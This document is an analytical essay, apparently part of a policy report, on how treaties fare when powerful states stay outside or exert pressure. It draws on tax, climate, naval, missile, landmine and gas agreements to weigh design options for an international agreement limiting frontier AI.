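In 2021 more than 130 countries and jurisdictions agreed that large multinational companies should pay tax of at least 15 percent on their profits wherever they earn them. If a company pays less than that in some country, the agreement lets governments collect the difference in a set order:

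- The country where the company earned the profit can charge a top-up tax.
- If it does not, the country where the parent company is based can collect the money.
- If that country does not either, other countries where the group operates can do so.

The last step discourages free-riding. A government cannot shelter its companies by staying out, because members tax them anyway and keep the revenue. This gives outsiders a reason to join without members having to impose tariffs.

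The United States responded by threatening a retaliatory tax. Republicans in the House of Representatives drafted Section 899, widely known as the "revenge tax". Quartz describes it as a charge of up to 15 percent on companies and investors from countries that the White House judged to be taxing American businesses unfairly. It targeted countries individually, so each government could avoid the tax by dropping its own rules.

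In June 2025 the G7 countries reached an understanding that exempted American companies, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, asked Congress to remove Section 899, as Axios reported in *"Revenge tax" being yanked from "big, beautiful bill," Bessent says* (2025). Britain's finance minister, Rachel Reeves, welcomed the "certainty and stability" this gave business, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The two leading Republicans on tax promised immediate action if other governments abandoned or delayed the deal.

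The wider group of 147 countries and jurisdictions adopted the arrangement on 5 January 2026. In its *OECD Side-by-Side Agreement Statement* (2026), the Irish government describes the arrangement as carrying out the G7's request. Under the new rules, a country can still charge American groups its own top-up tax on profits they earn there, but if it doesn't, other countries can no longer collect it (EY, 2026). The exemption applies to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026.

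The agreement survived and still applies in full to companies from elsewhere. American companies are still subject to the United States' own minimum taxes, which the deal recognises. But pressure removed the part of the agreement that was supposed to make staying out unprofitable. It also put companies from member countries at a disadvantage. If a French company and an American one both earn profits in a country without a top-up tax, France must tax the French company up to the agreed minimum, while the American one owes only what American law requires.

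In both cases, most members stayed and kept the institution but gave up part of its substance, which is an easier way to satisfy a powerful outsider than withdrawing. The tax agreement's membership therefore doesn't show the damage done to it.

### How other countries reacted when the United States left Paris

The Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, is a better test of whether an outside power's example alone draws members away, because the United States has left it twice without threatening to punish countries that stayed.

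Trump announced the first US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement in June 2017. A month later, the leaders of the other 19 G20 members declared the agreement irreversible. Nicaragua and Syria joined before the end of the year, making the United States the only country to reject it. No other country followed the United States out of the agreement, which it formally left in November 2020 and rejoined under Joe Biden in February 2021.

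The American decision may have slowed some countries that had not yet ratified. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, said in July 2017 that it made the Turkish parliament less likely to ratify. Turkey ratified in October 2021, eight months after the United States returned. But Turkey had been asking for climate finance throughout, and it received promises of loans at about the time it ratified.

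In January 2025, Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the Paris Agreement for a second time. Within two weeks, Indonesia's climate envoy, Hashim Djojohadikusumo, asked why Indonesia should comply if the United States would not. Argentina had already said it was reconsidering its membership. When the American withdrawal took effect a year later, both countries were still members and no other country had left.

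This is encouraging for members of an AI agreement, but Paris is very easy to stay in. Each country chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. Canada left Kyoto when it faced a large bill, and no country has faced one under Paris. An absent power might also lead other governments to stay but do less. Almost all countries missed the February 2025 deadline for new targets, though nobody knows how many would have met it if the United States had stayed.

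### Whether voters give up when other countries defect

Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz's *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (2014) tested a claim governments often make, that their voters would never accept sacrifices while other countries make none. It surveyed people in the United States and 25 other countries about how their own country should respond to what others did. The survey found little enthusiasm for strict reciprocity, in which a country restrains its use of fossil fuels only if others do the same. People were keener on punishing polluters with economic sanctions or criticising them in international forums, especially if they were breaking a treaty.

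In *Commitment failures are unlikely to undermine public support for the Paris agreement* (2019), Liam Beiser-McGrath and Thomas Bernauer used survey experiments in China and the United States. They randomly varied what people learned about other countries' records on their climate commitments, then compared the groups' support for the agreement. News of other countries' failures did little to reduce support.

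Voters do care how many countries take part when they choose between possible agreements. Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve (2013) showed people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States imaginary climate agreements with randomly chosen features. Agreements that included more countries were more popular, as were cheaper ones. Voters may care more about who else is joining while their government is deciding than about defections once it has joined. If so, an outside power's example should do more to keep countries from joining than to make members leave, which is roughly what happened with the Paris Agreement.

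These experiments apply only partly to AI. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer questioned people in the two countries most likely to be outside powers, so their results are weak evidence of how Germans or Koreans would react to an American refusal. Voters may also feel differently about restraint that could leave their country weaker than an armed rival. And governments listen to industry as well as to voters, as the push by European companies to delay the AI Act showed.

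### The military AI summits

Three summits on responsible military AI are the closest thing to an experiment on AI agreements themselves. Each produced a voluntary text, and the two leading AI powers dropped out one after the other. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, compares the three summits.

| Summit | United States | China | States that endorsed |
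|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | More than 50 |
| Seoul, 2024 | Endorsed | Did not | More than 60 |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Did not | Did not | 45 by mid-2026 |

Support appears to have held up while either the United States or China remained, and to have fallen when both were gone. It rose in 2024 when China was absent, so losing a leading power does not always deter others. American absence may matter more because most of the states that endorse these texts are American allies, but three summits are too few to establish this, especially when so much else changed between them.

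The fall in endorsements is also smaller than it first appeared. Only 35 of the 85 states at A Coruña signed on the day. The total reached 40 by late February, and the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45, so ten governments signed knowing that both powers had refused. Fewer states attended than in Seoul, where there were more than 90, so the share of attending states that endorsed fell from about two thirds to just over half.

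Many countries at the summit held back from signing. Several attendees and delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies, and uncertainty about where it would lead, had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements (*US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, Reuters report in Dawn, 2026). Trump had revived his demand for Greenland weeks earlier.

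A government that avoids signing because it might annoy Washington is responding to a threat that nobody has made, rather than to open pressure or example. The agreement loses a signatory whatever the reason, but such caution could fade when relations improve, whereas a government that thinks the text is pointless would still stay away.

The Spanish list offers a rough check. It includes 22 of the European Union's 27 members, all but Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia. The first four border Russia and depend heavily on American protection. They may have stayed off the list for fear of offending Washington, or for fear of Russia, which they gave as their reason for leaving the treaty against landmines at the time. Dependence on the United States cannot be the whole explanation, because Ukraine, Japan and South Korea signed and need American support at least as much. Finland and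 Norway, which also border Russia, signed too.

The content and timing of the text may also have discouraged some governments from signing. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even without legal force. The 20 principles included clear chains of command, testing and sharing information about national oversight. A Beijing Daily reporter attributed China's refusal to nearly the opposite problem, the vagueness of terms such as "responsible use", according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. RSIS adds that the summit took place months late and had lost momentum. The text was hardly radical, since RSIS notes that it omitted three of the five main recommendations of the summits' own expert commission, including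 a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons.

### Two AI votes of confidence without Washington

A week after A Coruña, on 12 February 2026, the UN General Assembly appointed 40 experts to a scientific panel on AI. The United States called the panel an overreach and demanded a recorded vote, so each government had to take a public position. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) records 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to an expert nominated by Russia.

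The comparison is useful because transatlantic relations had not improved in the seven days between the two events. The European Union welcomed the panel on behalf of all its members, including the five that did not sign in A Coruña. Those five were evidently willing to publicly disagree with Washington about AI, at least when the subject was not military. The vote was slightly less lopsided than it looks, since 72 of the UN's 193 members took no part. Some may have stayed away to avoid offending the United States, although absences are common in the General Assembly.

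Voting for the panel committed governments to very little. The panel reviews existing research and publishes an annual report, and no state has to change its policy in response. China supported it, so a government that voted in favour was siding with one of the two leading powers. The panel also needed only a majority, so its creation didn't depend on the United States.

The AI summit in Paris in February 2025 had a similar outcome. Vice-President JD Vance warned there against excessive regulation, and the United States refused to sign the closing statement. About 60 countries signed anyway, including China, India, Japan, South Korea and Canada. Britain also declined, saying that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The British government denied that it was following the American lead, though outsiders cannot check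 this. Even if Britain did follow the United States, it was a rare exception among close American allies.

### How much each agreement demanded

Members mostly kept to agreements that required little of them and had more trouble keeping to demanding ones. The table includes the Kyoto Protocol, which the United States stayed out of without campaigning to punish countries that joined.

| | The power was absent or opposed | The power also threatened members |
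|---|---|---|
| Little demanded | Paris Agreement: nobody followed the US out by January 2026. Paris AI summit: about 60 signed. UN panel: 117 votes to 2 | No case here |
| A lot demanded | Kyoto: Canada left, Japan and Russia refused further targets, most others stayed | Shipping: postponed twice and weakened. Minimum tax: American groups exempted from key parts |

The A Coruña text attracted fewer states than its predecessor, even though it was voluntary and nobody has reported explicit threats. Its military subject is a plausible reason, because military limits create a dilemma for governments that a scientific report does not. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" between responsible limits and the fear of restricting themselves more than their adversaries.

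One cell in the table is probably empty because the United States made its strongest threats when an agreement would have charged American companies money, and had little reason to spend effort opposing documents that changed nothing. These cases therefore cannot show how much of the damage came from the threats and how much from the burden the agreements imposed. The good record of undemanding agreements is also a poor guide to what would happen to a strict one.

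An AI agreement could avoid some pressure by limiting only what members' own developers do. But most countries have few or no frontier developers and would have to regulate the American models sold there to protect their citizens. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and chip export restrictions against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. Few governments could replace those chips, so the threat would be serious for almost any member.

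Members can design a treaty to make themselves harder to pressure. At the IMO, the United States could focus on a single date, when a handful of states could change the outcome. A treaty has no such date if it stays open for signature and many different groups of states could bring it into force. Frightening one state then achieves little if another can take its place. The Council of Europe's AI convention is designed this way, but this does not protect members after they join. An outside power can still press each of them to interpret its duties narrowly or exempt foreign companies.

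## When the outside power is a military rival

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, four of the five EU members missing from the A Coruña list, left the treaty against landmines at about the same time. They left because they thought Russia might attack and they wanted mines to defend themselves. Russia had not threatened them over the treaty.

A country that gives up a weapon while its enemy keeps it may lose a war, which is worse than the money it might waste by cutting emissions while others do not. Even a small chance of defeat can outweigh everything a member gains from an agreement.

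In the previous section's example, a treaty with seven members leaves each of them 11 better off. Suppose a military rival stays outside, and a member believes that defeat would leave it 100 worse off. That member stays in the treaty as long as it thinks its restraint raises the chance of defeat by less than 11 percentage points. If defeat would leave it 1,000 worse off, the limit is 1.1 points. No intelligence agency can estimate a risk that precisely, so one alarming report could lead a government to withdraw.

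The danger also depends on timing. A member that discovers a rival's build-up needs time to respond, and may fall behind in the meantime:

time behind = time to notice + legal delay + time to build a response − time the rival needs

If a rival needs 48 months to build a weapon, and a treaty member takes six months to notice, six to withdraw from the treaty and 36 to build its own, both finish at the same time. If the rival needs only 12 months, it has the weapon three years before the member does. Whether the member can accept that gap depends on what the rival could do in those years.

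### Battleships without Japan

Japan walked out of naval talks in London on 15 January 1936. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, American and British leaders showed little alarm because they were confident of winning any arms race. In March, Britain, France, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and India signed a treaty anyway. Norman Davis, who headed the American delegation, regretted in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* (1936) that Japan and Italy had not signed and that the treaty did not limit total fleet size.

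It did limit individual ships. The text, available in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, gave members three ways to respond to events outside it:

- Battleship guns could measure at most 14 inches across the bore. The limit would rise to 16 if Japan or Italy had not accepted it by April 1937.
- Battleships could displace at most 35,000 tons. If an outsider authorised, built or bought a bigger one, members could exceed the limit as far as their security required, after three months of consultation.
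- A member at war could suspend any of its obligations.

Members also had to tell one another the details of each new ship at least four months before starting work on it. Japan was not a member, so it did not have to give them any information.

The gun limit rose automatically when Japan refused to accept it. The United States fitted the larger guns, while Britain kept 14-inch guns on its new battleships because a redesign would have delayed the ships by about 18 months.

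Raising the size limit required evidence. Japan began building the battleship Yamato in November 1937, and two months later the American naval attaché in Tokyo reported two ships well over 35,000 tons. Time reported that Britain, France and the United States asked Japan whether it was building 46,000-ton battleships. Japan would not tell them. In March the American secretary of state, Hull (1938), admitted that there was no "completely convincing evidence" of an oversized ship. He then suggested wording for a note that justified exceeding the limit on the grounds that Japan's secrecy left the members "no alternative" but to accept the reports.

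The members still had to agree on a new limit. The United States first wanted no limit, then offered 45,000 tons as the lowest it could accept. According to Hansard (1938), Britain wanted a lower limit but signed on 30 June and said it would not exceed 40,000 tons for the time being. France had already said it would keep to 35,000 tons unless another European power went higher, according to Papers Past's *Navy Strength*. Italy joined the looser agreement in December, according to the UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938). Each country loosened its limits according to the rival it feared, and the Pacific rivalry that most worried the United States mattered less to France.

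The suspicion about Japan was correct, but the estimates were far too low. The Yamato displaced about 65,000 tons, according to Chen, and carried 18-inch guns. American naval intelligence still listed it at 40,000 tons in August 1944, according to NavWeaps. The Yamato entered service in December 1941, 14 months before the Iowa, the first American battleship built to the new limit. The delay did the United States little harm, because aircraft carriers mattered more than battleships in the Pacific war.

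The outbreak of war ended the remaining limits within weeks. France suspended the treaty on 10 September 1939, and Britain and four Commonwealth countries did the same that month. The United States was still neutral, but it suspended all its obligations on 2 October because several other members had suspended theirs (Hull, 1939).

### Missiles with China outside

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. China was never a party, so it could build as many as it liked. The treaty had no end date, but either party could leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests.

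The immediate problem was Russia, which had inherited the Soviet obligations. American intelligence believed Russia had begun developing a banned cruise missile by the mid-2000s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The United States noticed suspicious activity as early as 2008, accused Russia publicly in 2014 and concluded that it had deployed the missile in December 2016. Russia denied any violation.

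The United States kept to the treaty for more than four years after publicly accusing Russia of breaking it. In 2017 the defence secretary, Jim Mattis, did not expect the missile to give Russia a "significant military advantage". The treaty had never covered missiles launched from ships or aircraft, so the United States already had other ways to strike the same targets.

In *Remarks in an Exchange With Reporters in Elko, Nevada*, Trump (2018) announced that the United States would leave the INF Treaty. He blamed Russian violations, but also said it was "unacceptable" for the United States to comply while both Russia and China developed such missiles. The United States gave formal notice in February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August. *Completes INF Treaty Withdrawal* (Bugos, 2019) reports that Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, then called Russia "solely responsible" for the treaty's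 end.

These statements make it hard to say how much China mattered. The United States had accepted China's absence for three decades, but China's missile force had grown greatly. Firstpost quotes an analyst's estimate that about 95 percent of the missiles in China's rocket force would have violated the treaty if China had joined. The US Army first sent a launcher for such missiles overseas in 2024, to the Philippines. Russia's violation gave Washington a legal reason to leave, and China's missiles probably made Washington less interested in saving the treaty.

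The United States had destroyed 846 missiles under the INF Treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty*, so it had to develop new ones. The Pentagon planned to test a new cruise missile in August 2019 and thought it could deploy it 18 months later, while a ballistic missile would take at least five years (Congressional Research Service, 2019). Even the cruise missile would arrive about four years after the Russian deployment.

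### Landmines on Russia's border

The 1997 mine-ban convention forbids members to use, make or keep anti-personnel mines. Russia, the United States and China never joined. Lithuania, Estonia and Latvia joined between 2003 and 2005, and Finland and Poland in 2012. All five accepted the ban even though Russia, their most dangerous neighbour, had rejected it. Finland destroyed about a million mines.

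Russia remained outside the convention, but its neighbours came to see it as more dangerous. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia laid mines there on a huge scale. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states recommended leaving the convention because the threat to NATO countries near Russia and Belarus had increased, and in April Finland announced that it planned to leave too. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February.

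About 160 states remained in the treaty, including Norway, which also borders Russia. Minefields would be more useful to Finland, though, because its border with Russia is more than 1,300 kilometres long, while Norway's is about 200.

The Ottawa Convention on landmines allows no reservations, so Finland could not keep the ban everywhere except along its eastern border. A member may leave on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over. Ukraine, a member since 2005, therefore could not leave. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the convention, although the text does not provide for suspension.

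The wartime rule should keep members from abandoning the ban when they are most tempted to use mines, but it also gives a government that expects an attack a reason to leave while it still can. By contrast, members of the 1936 naval treaty could suspend it once war began, so they had less reason to leave beforehand.

### Gas and the right to answer in kind

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of poison gas and bacteria in war. It revived a gas ban from an earlier agreement that had failed because too few countries ratified it, according to American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament*. The United States and Japan signed the protocol but did not ratify it until the 1970s.

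France, Britain and the Soviet Union joined the Geneva Protocol with reservations, which are formal statements limiting what a state accepts. Their promise not to use gas covered only other members, and only as long as the enemy and its allies did not use it either. Because the promise did not cover states outside the protocol, they did not have to leave it when they felt threatened by such a state.

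The protocol also let members make and store gas, so a country that suffered a gas attack could retaliate almost immediately from its own stocks. The mine-ban convention and the missile treaty, by contrast, required members to destroy the banned weapons.

The major powers did not use gas against one another on the battlefields of Europe in the Second World War. Fear of retaliation probably explains this better than the Geneva Protocol does. The protocol did not bind the United States, but Franklin Roosevelt promised in 1943 not to use gas first and threatened to retaliate if an enemy did. Gas attacks were more common against countries that could not retaliate in kind. Italy used gas in Ethiopia, Japan used it in China, and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s. Ethiopia and Iran were members of the protocol, as were their attackers, so the reservations that let members use gas against outsiders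 do not explain those violations.

The protocol is still in force, and many states have dropped their reservations. But in its original form it required little of them, and several kept large stocks of gas for decades. A separate convention, opened for signature in 1993, banned the stocks as well.

### Bending and breaking

| Agreement | Rival outside | What members could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
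| Naval treaty, 1936 | Japan | Exceed limits if an outsider did, suspend duties in war | Limits rose in 1937 and 1938, then lapsed in autumn 1939 |
| Missile treaty, 1987 | China, while Russia broke the rules from inside | Leave on six months' notice for supreme interests | Ended completely in 2019 after 31 years |
| Mine-ban convention, 1997 | Russia | Leave on six months' notice, but not during a war | Five members left, about 160 stayed |
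| Gas protocol, 1925 | United States and Japan | Use gas against non-members, or in reply to its use | Still in force, despite violations in several wars |

The escalation clause in the naval treaty loosened its limits gradually. It kept a limit of 45,000 tons, although the United States would have preferred none, and Britain and France could choose lower ones. Members then used their right to suspend the treaty in war, which ended all its limits at once. The reservations to the gas protocol never lifted the whole ban, because they released a member from it only towards particular enemies.

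Under a withdrawal clause, a worried government can either keep all of a treaty's limits or leave. If it leaves, none of the limits bind it after the notice period. Withdrawal did the most damage to the missile treaty, which had only two active parties and ended when one left. The mine ban lost the members most exposed to Russia but continued among the rest.

But flexible clauses have drawbacks. An escalation clause can spread an arms race to members that do not fear the outsider, since the higher limit applies to everyone. Outsiders can also use the clause as an excuse. In April 1938 Japanese naval circles claimed that the American decision to exceed the limits would compel Japan to build bigger ships, although Japan had already been building the Yamato for five months. Reservations leave non-members unprotected. The four cases also cannot show how much the clauses mattered, because the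 weapons differed so much. Generals doubted that gas was useful, while Finland's army wanted mines.

### Which clauses would suit AI

Existing AI agreements mostly avoid the problem by excluding military uses. The Council of Europe's convention does not cover national defence and does not require members to apply it to activities that protect national security. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The military AI summits produced texts that cover armed forces, but these are voluntary.

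These exemptions make the agreements easier to join, since Finland does not have to give up any weapons to ratify the convention. They would not work for limits on frontier AI, because the same model can help a company write software and an army plan cyberattacks. If an agreement limited large training runs but exempted defence, a defence ministry could order a run that a company could not legally start. Without the exemption, each member would limit its own military power while a rival outside the agreement faced no such limits.

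A rule about using AI weapons could follow the Geneva Protocol. Members could promise that a human would approve every strike against another member, unless that member stopped doing the same. They could still develop faster systems and keep them ready in case a rival used them first. Soldiers would need to practice both methods, but members would not have to build a new weapon after a war began.

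Reservations of this kind make no sense for a limit on training. If people lost control of a dangerous model built for use against a rival, the harm would spread beyond that rival's borders.

An escalation clause is more plausible. If an outside power exceeded the 10²⁴-operation limit that Scher and colleagues propose for training runs, members could raise their own limit to 10²⁵ instead of abandoning it. But unlike a bigger battleship, which mainly endangers the enemy, a more capable model may also endanger the country that trains it. Each increase would therefore reduce the safety that the agreement was supposed to provide.

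### Less time and less to see

Japan needed four years to build the battleship Yamato, but Scher and colleagues think a Chinese company could catch up in about six months if the United States paused AI development. The missile treaty and the mine-ban convention both require six months' notice to withdraw. If an AI agreement did the same, a leading country could lose its whole lead before it could resume work.

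A rival's progress would also be harder to see. Satellites can find a large data centre and analysts can estimate its electricity use, but neither method shows what the chips are doing. McBride and Thierer argue that proper monitoring would need deep access to models, data and code, and that states are very unlikely to grant it when so much money and their security are at stake.

One technical answer is to fit AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor that proves how their owners use them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that inspectors could examine a random sample of one in every thousand devices in detail. They would have a 63 percent chance of picking at least one compromised device if there were 1,000 of them, but only a 0.1 percent chance if there were one. Secret large-scale training would require many compromised devices, but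 stealing a finished model might require only one, so the paper adds other checks.

This could build trust between members, but an outside power would have no duty to install the processors or admit inspectors. Members would have to rely on spies and satellites, as the naval powers relied on their attachés in Tokyo. They could treat secrecy as evidence of a build-up, as Hull did with Japan. He was right, but if an outside power were only protecting trade secrets, members who reasoned the same way would abandon their restraint needlessly.

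MIRI's draft deals with withdrawal differently from all four older treaties. A state that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice. During that time it must help inspectors ensure that it cannot build dangerous AI afterwards, which includes handing over or disabling its large chip clusters and chip factories. After it left, the other members could still act against it if they had credible evidence that it was working on superintelligence.

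Each party to the missile treaty was free to arm once the notice period ended, whereas a country leaving under the draft would have to surrender its chips by then. The requirement rests on the premise that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, whoever built it, so building it would be no defence against a rival doing the same. But a government that does not share this premise would be giving up its only means of catching up, just when it had become frightened enough to leave. The United States and China together could probably enforce the requirement on a smaller state, but if one of them wanted to leave, the other members would have no safe way to make it comply.

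### If the first to succeed wins everything

All these clauses assume that a member can respond after a rival has moved ahead. Advanced AI might make that impossible. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could be militarily decisive. The leading state might disable an enemy's weapons or invent ones that the enemy could not counter. A legal right to catch up would then be useless, so a state should either refuse to join or leave as soon as it suspects that a rival is moving ahead.

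In terms of the earlier example, the loss from defeat is so large that almost no added risk of it is acceptable. But racing may also carry a risk of losing everything. Suppose restraint raises a country's chance of defeat by 5 percentage points and lowers the chance of an equally bad AI catastrophe by 10 points. Restraint is then the better choice, however large the loss. This reply holds only if the country's restraint makes a catastrophe less likely. If the outside power would cause one anyway, restraint only adds to the risk of defeat.

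A short lead might not be decisive. Only the United States had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Today several countries have nuclear weapons, some of them on submarines that are very hard to find. Even a very capable AI system would need time to design, build and test the means to destroy them all. Nobody knows how long that would take, and cyberattacks could be faster to prepare than weapons that have to be manufactured.

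Members could also respond earlier. The naval treaty let its members act once an outsider had authorised an oversized ship, years before the ship was ready for combat. An AI agreement could let members respond when an outsider starts building a very large data centre, since that usually takes longer than training a model in it. To use this warning, members would have to keep enough chips and skilled people to resume AI development quickly. Those reserves would make it easier for members to stay in the agreement, but also easier for any of them to cheat.

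The argument about a decisive lead is weakest for countries that are not close to having one. Canada or South Korea would be behind the United States and China whether or not it limited its own frontier developers, so the limits would add little to its risk of defeat. Such a country would have more reason to worry about rules that kept its army from using AI that others had already built.

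## What members can gain by going ahead without reluctant powers

A power that dislikes an agreement can do more damage by joining the negotiations than by staying out. In Geneva, the United States and Russia took part in the talks on autonomous weapons and weakened the mandate. States that negotiate without a reluctant power can write stricter rules, and they will have a working institution if that power later changes its mind. But they give up whatever restraint it might have accepted.

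### One limit for everyone, or one for each

A common piece of advice is to start a treaty with a small, committed group. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explains this advice with an example from George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom. Suppose eleven states must agree on a single limit for a pollutant. If a majority decides, the middle state's preferred limit wins. That is the sixth strictest state when all eleven vote, but the third strictest if the five strictest go ahead alone. Requiring consensus among all eleven weakens the limit further, because it cannot be stricter than the laxest state will accept.

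Gilligan objects that the advice makes sense only if every member must accept the same limit. Treaties can set different limits, as Kyoto did when it gave each industrialised country its own target. In Gilligan's model, one state proposes a treaty with a separate limit for each state it invites, and all of them must accept. The table shows pollution in an example with five states, one of which wants to pollute twice as much as the others.

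| | No treaty | Treaty without the reluctant state | Treaty with all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that proposes the treaty | 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Each of the other three | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Reluctant state | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| World total | 6 | 3.47 | 2.18 |

When the reluctant state joins, three of the other states cut their pollution more, because they value its cuts enough to accept tougher limits in exchange.

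However, the reluctant state would rather stay outside the four-state treaty than join the larger one. It joins only because it cannot free-ride in the model. If it refuses, the others have no treaty and must bargain again. Gilligan acknowledges this limitation. If the state will not join on any terms, the other four can still cut world pollution by 42 percent.

An AI agreement could allow some states more large training runs than others, or give some states longer to comply. A summit declaration has a single text for everyone, so if a reluctant signatory gets wording removed, the other signatories lose it too.

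### Asking less of more states

Members can also try to attract reluctant states by asking less of them. To model this, suppose each state in the ten-state example chooses how many units of restraint to exercise, rather than only whether to restrain itself. Each unit adds 1 to every state's payoff, and exercising q units subtracts q²/2 from that state's own payoff.

A state acting alone chooses one unit. In a coalition of k states that maximises its members' joint welfare, each member chooses k units. In Finus (2004), in *Modesty Pays*, members agree on only a share of that amount. If the share is a, each member exercises a × k units, and in this example no member gains by leaving as long as

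a(2k − 1) ≥ ½ + a²k²/2.

| Share of the joint optimum | States that join | Units per member | World total | World welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 3 | 16 | 143 |
| 50% | 6 | 3 | 22 | 191 |
| 40% | 8 | 3.2 | 27.6 | 234 |
| 35% | 10 | 3.5 | 35 | 289 |
| 25% | 10 | 2.5 | 25 | 219 |

The most ambitious treaty attracts only three states, much as in the earlier pollution models. A treaty that requires 35 percent attracts all ten, and each does more than a member of the ambitious treaty. Lowering the requirement further achieves less, because there are no more states to attract. None of these treaties comes close to full cooperation, which would produce 100 units and a welfare of 500.

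Finus and Maus, in *Modesty may pay!*, likewise conclude that modest targets can explain larger and more successful treaties. Barrett (2018) uses a slightly weaker assumption about how rational states are, and finds that countries will often do better with a "broad but shallow" treaty than with a "narrow but deep" one.

These results assume that a state stays out because it would give up too much by showing restraint. If one power instead refuses on principle, the other nine would still join at a 35 percent share, and the world total would fall from 35 units to about 29. But the nine could then raise the share to 38 percent without losing anyone, which would bring the total to about 32. Members therefore have good reason to ask for little while a reluctant power might still join, and for more once it clearly won't.

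### The mine ban without American exceptions

In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a ban on anti-personnel mines. Five months earlier, talks that required consensus under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had produced only partial restrictions. About 90 states negotiated the ban in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote if they could not reach consensus.

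The United States had joined the process only a few weeks before, and it wanted several changes:

- an exception for mines in Korea
- a definition that let it keep the anti-personnel mines it packed together with anti-tank mines
- either a nine-year delay for states that wanted one, or an entry threshold of 60 states that included all five permanent members of the UN Security Council and three quarters of the countries that had made or used mines
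- stronger verification
- a right to withdraw if a member's supreme national interests were at stake

With that threshold, the treaty would still not be in force today, because China, Russia and the United States have never joined.

The other states refused the exceptions the United States wanted, and on 17 September it gave up. They adopted the text the next day, 122 countries signed it in December, and it took effect in March 1999. The treaty could have been stricter, since it does not cover anti-vehicle mines, even those with devices that explode when somebody tries to move them.

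On Gilligan's reasoning, the exception for Korea might have been worth accepting, because it would not have allowed mines anywhere else. But other countries with dangerous borders could have asked for the same exception, and a total ban is easier to defend in public than one with a special rule for the world's richest army.

### What the states outside the mine ban did

*Landmine Monitor*, a regular report by campaigners for the ban, tracks members and outsiders alike.

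| | Before the ban | Since the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Production | More than 50 countries had made anti-personnel mines | 12 countries on the list of producers in 2024 |
| Trade | Many countries exported them, but the United States stopped in 1992 | Almost no known exports by governments until the United States approved mines for Ukraine in 2024 |
| Use | Common in wars on several continents | New use by two governments in 2006–07 and four in 2023–24 |

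The list of producers includes countries that have not ruled out making mines, so fewer than 12 may actually be making them. The United States has not produced mines since 1997. Between the 1991 Gulf War and the end of 2024, its forces are known to have used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002.

In *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), the political scientist Adam Bower argues that the mine ban treaty changed how even states outside it behave. The record is consistent with this, but some of the change came before the treaty. The United States had banned mine exports five years earlier, and public opinion had already turned against mines. Outsiders can also easily reverse their restraint. Barack Obama limited American use of mines to Korea in 2014, Donald Trump lifted the limit in 2020, and Joe Biden restored it in 2022 but sent mines to Ukraine in 2024.

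A more serious objection is that states gave up only a weapon they valued little. A 1996 study by the International Committee of the Red Cross, covering 26 conflicts since 1940, found that mines had rarely made much difference to the outcome. Many members had never relied on them. The five members that left in 2025 and 2026 had come to think they needed mines against Russia, as one would expect if the objection is right.

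Even so, a weapon of little military value can do great harm to civilians. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from about 25 a day in 1999 to about nine in 2013, then rose to about 16 in 2023 as wars spread. Some of the earlier fall came from wars ending and from mine clearance, which members promised to do and richer members helped pay for.

The closest AI equivalent would be something armies can already do without, such as letting software decide on its own to launch a nuclear weapon. A coalition could ban that completely, and its example might influence outsiders. Limits on frontier models would be much harder, because governments expect those models to make them richer and stronger.

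### Why France and China joined the non-proliferation treaty

None of the three largest military powers has joined the mine ban in more than 25 years. The two recognized nuclear powers that initially stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty did join, but it took 22 years.

France said in 1968 that it would not sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but would behave like a member. China denounced the treaty as a way for the United States and the Soviet Union to keep their nuclear monopoly. Both countries created proliferation risks while outside it. France agreed in the 1970s to sell Pakistan and South Korea plants that could extract plutonium for bombs, but dropped both deals after American pressure. China helped Pakistan with its bomb programme, according to American officials, and secretly agreed to build a reactor in Algeria.

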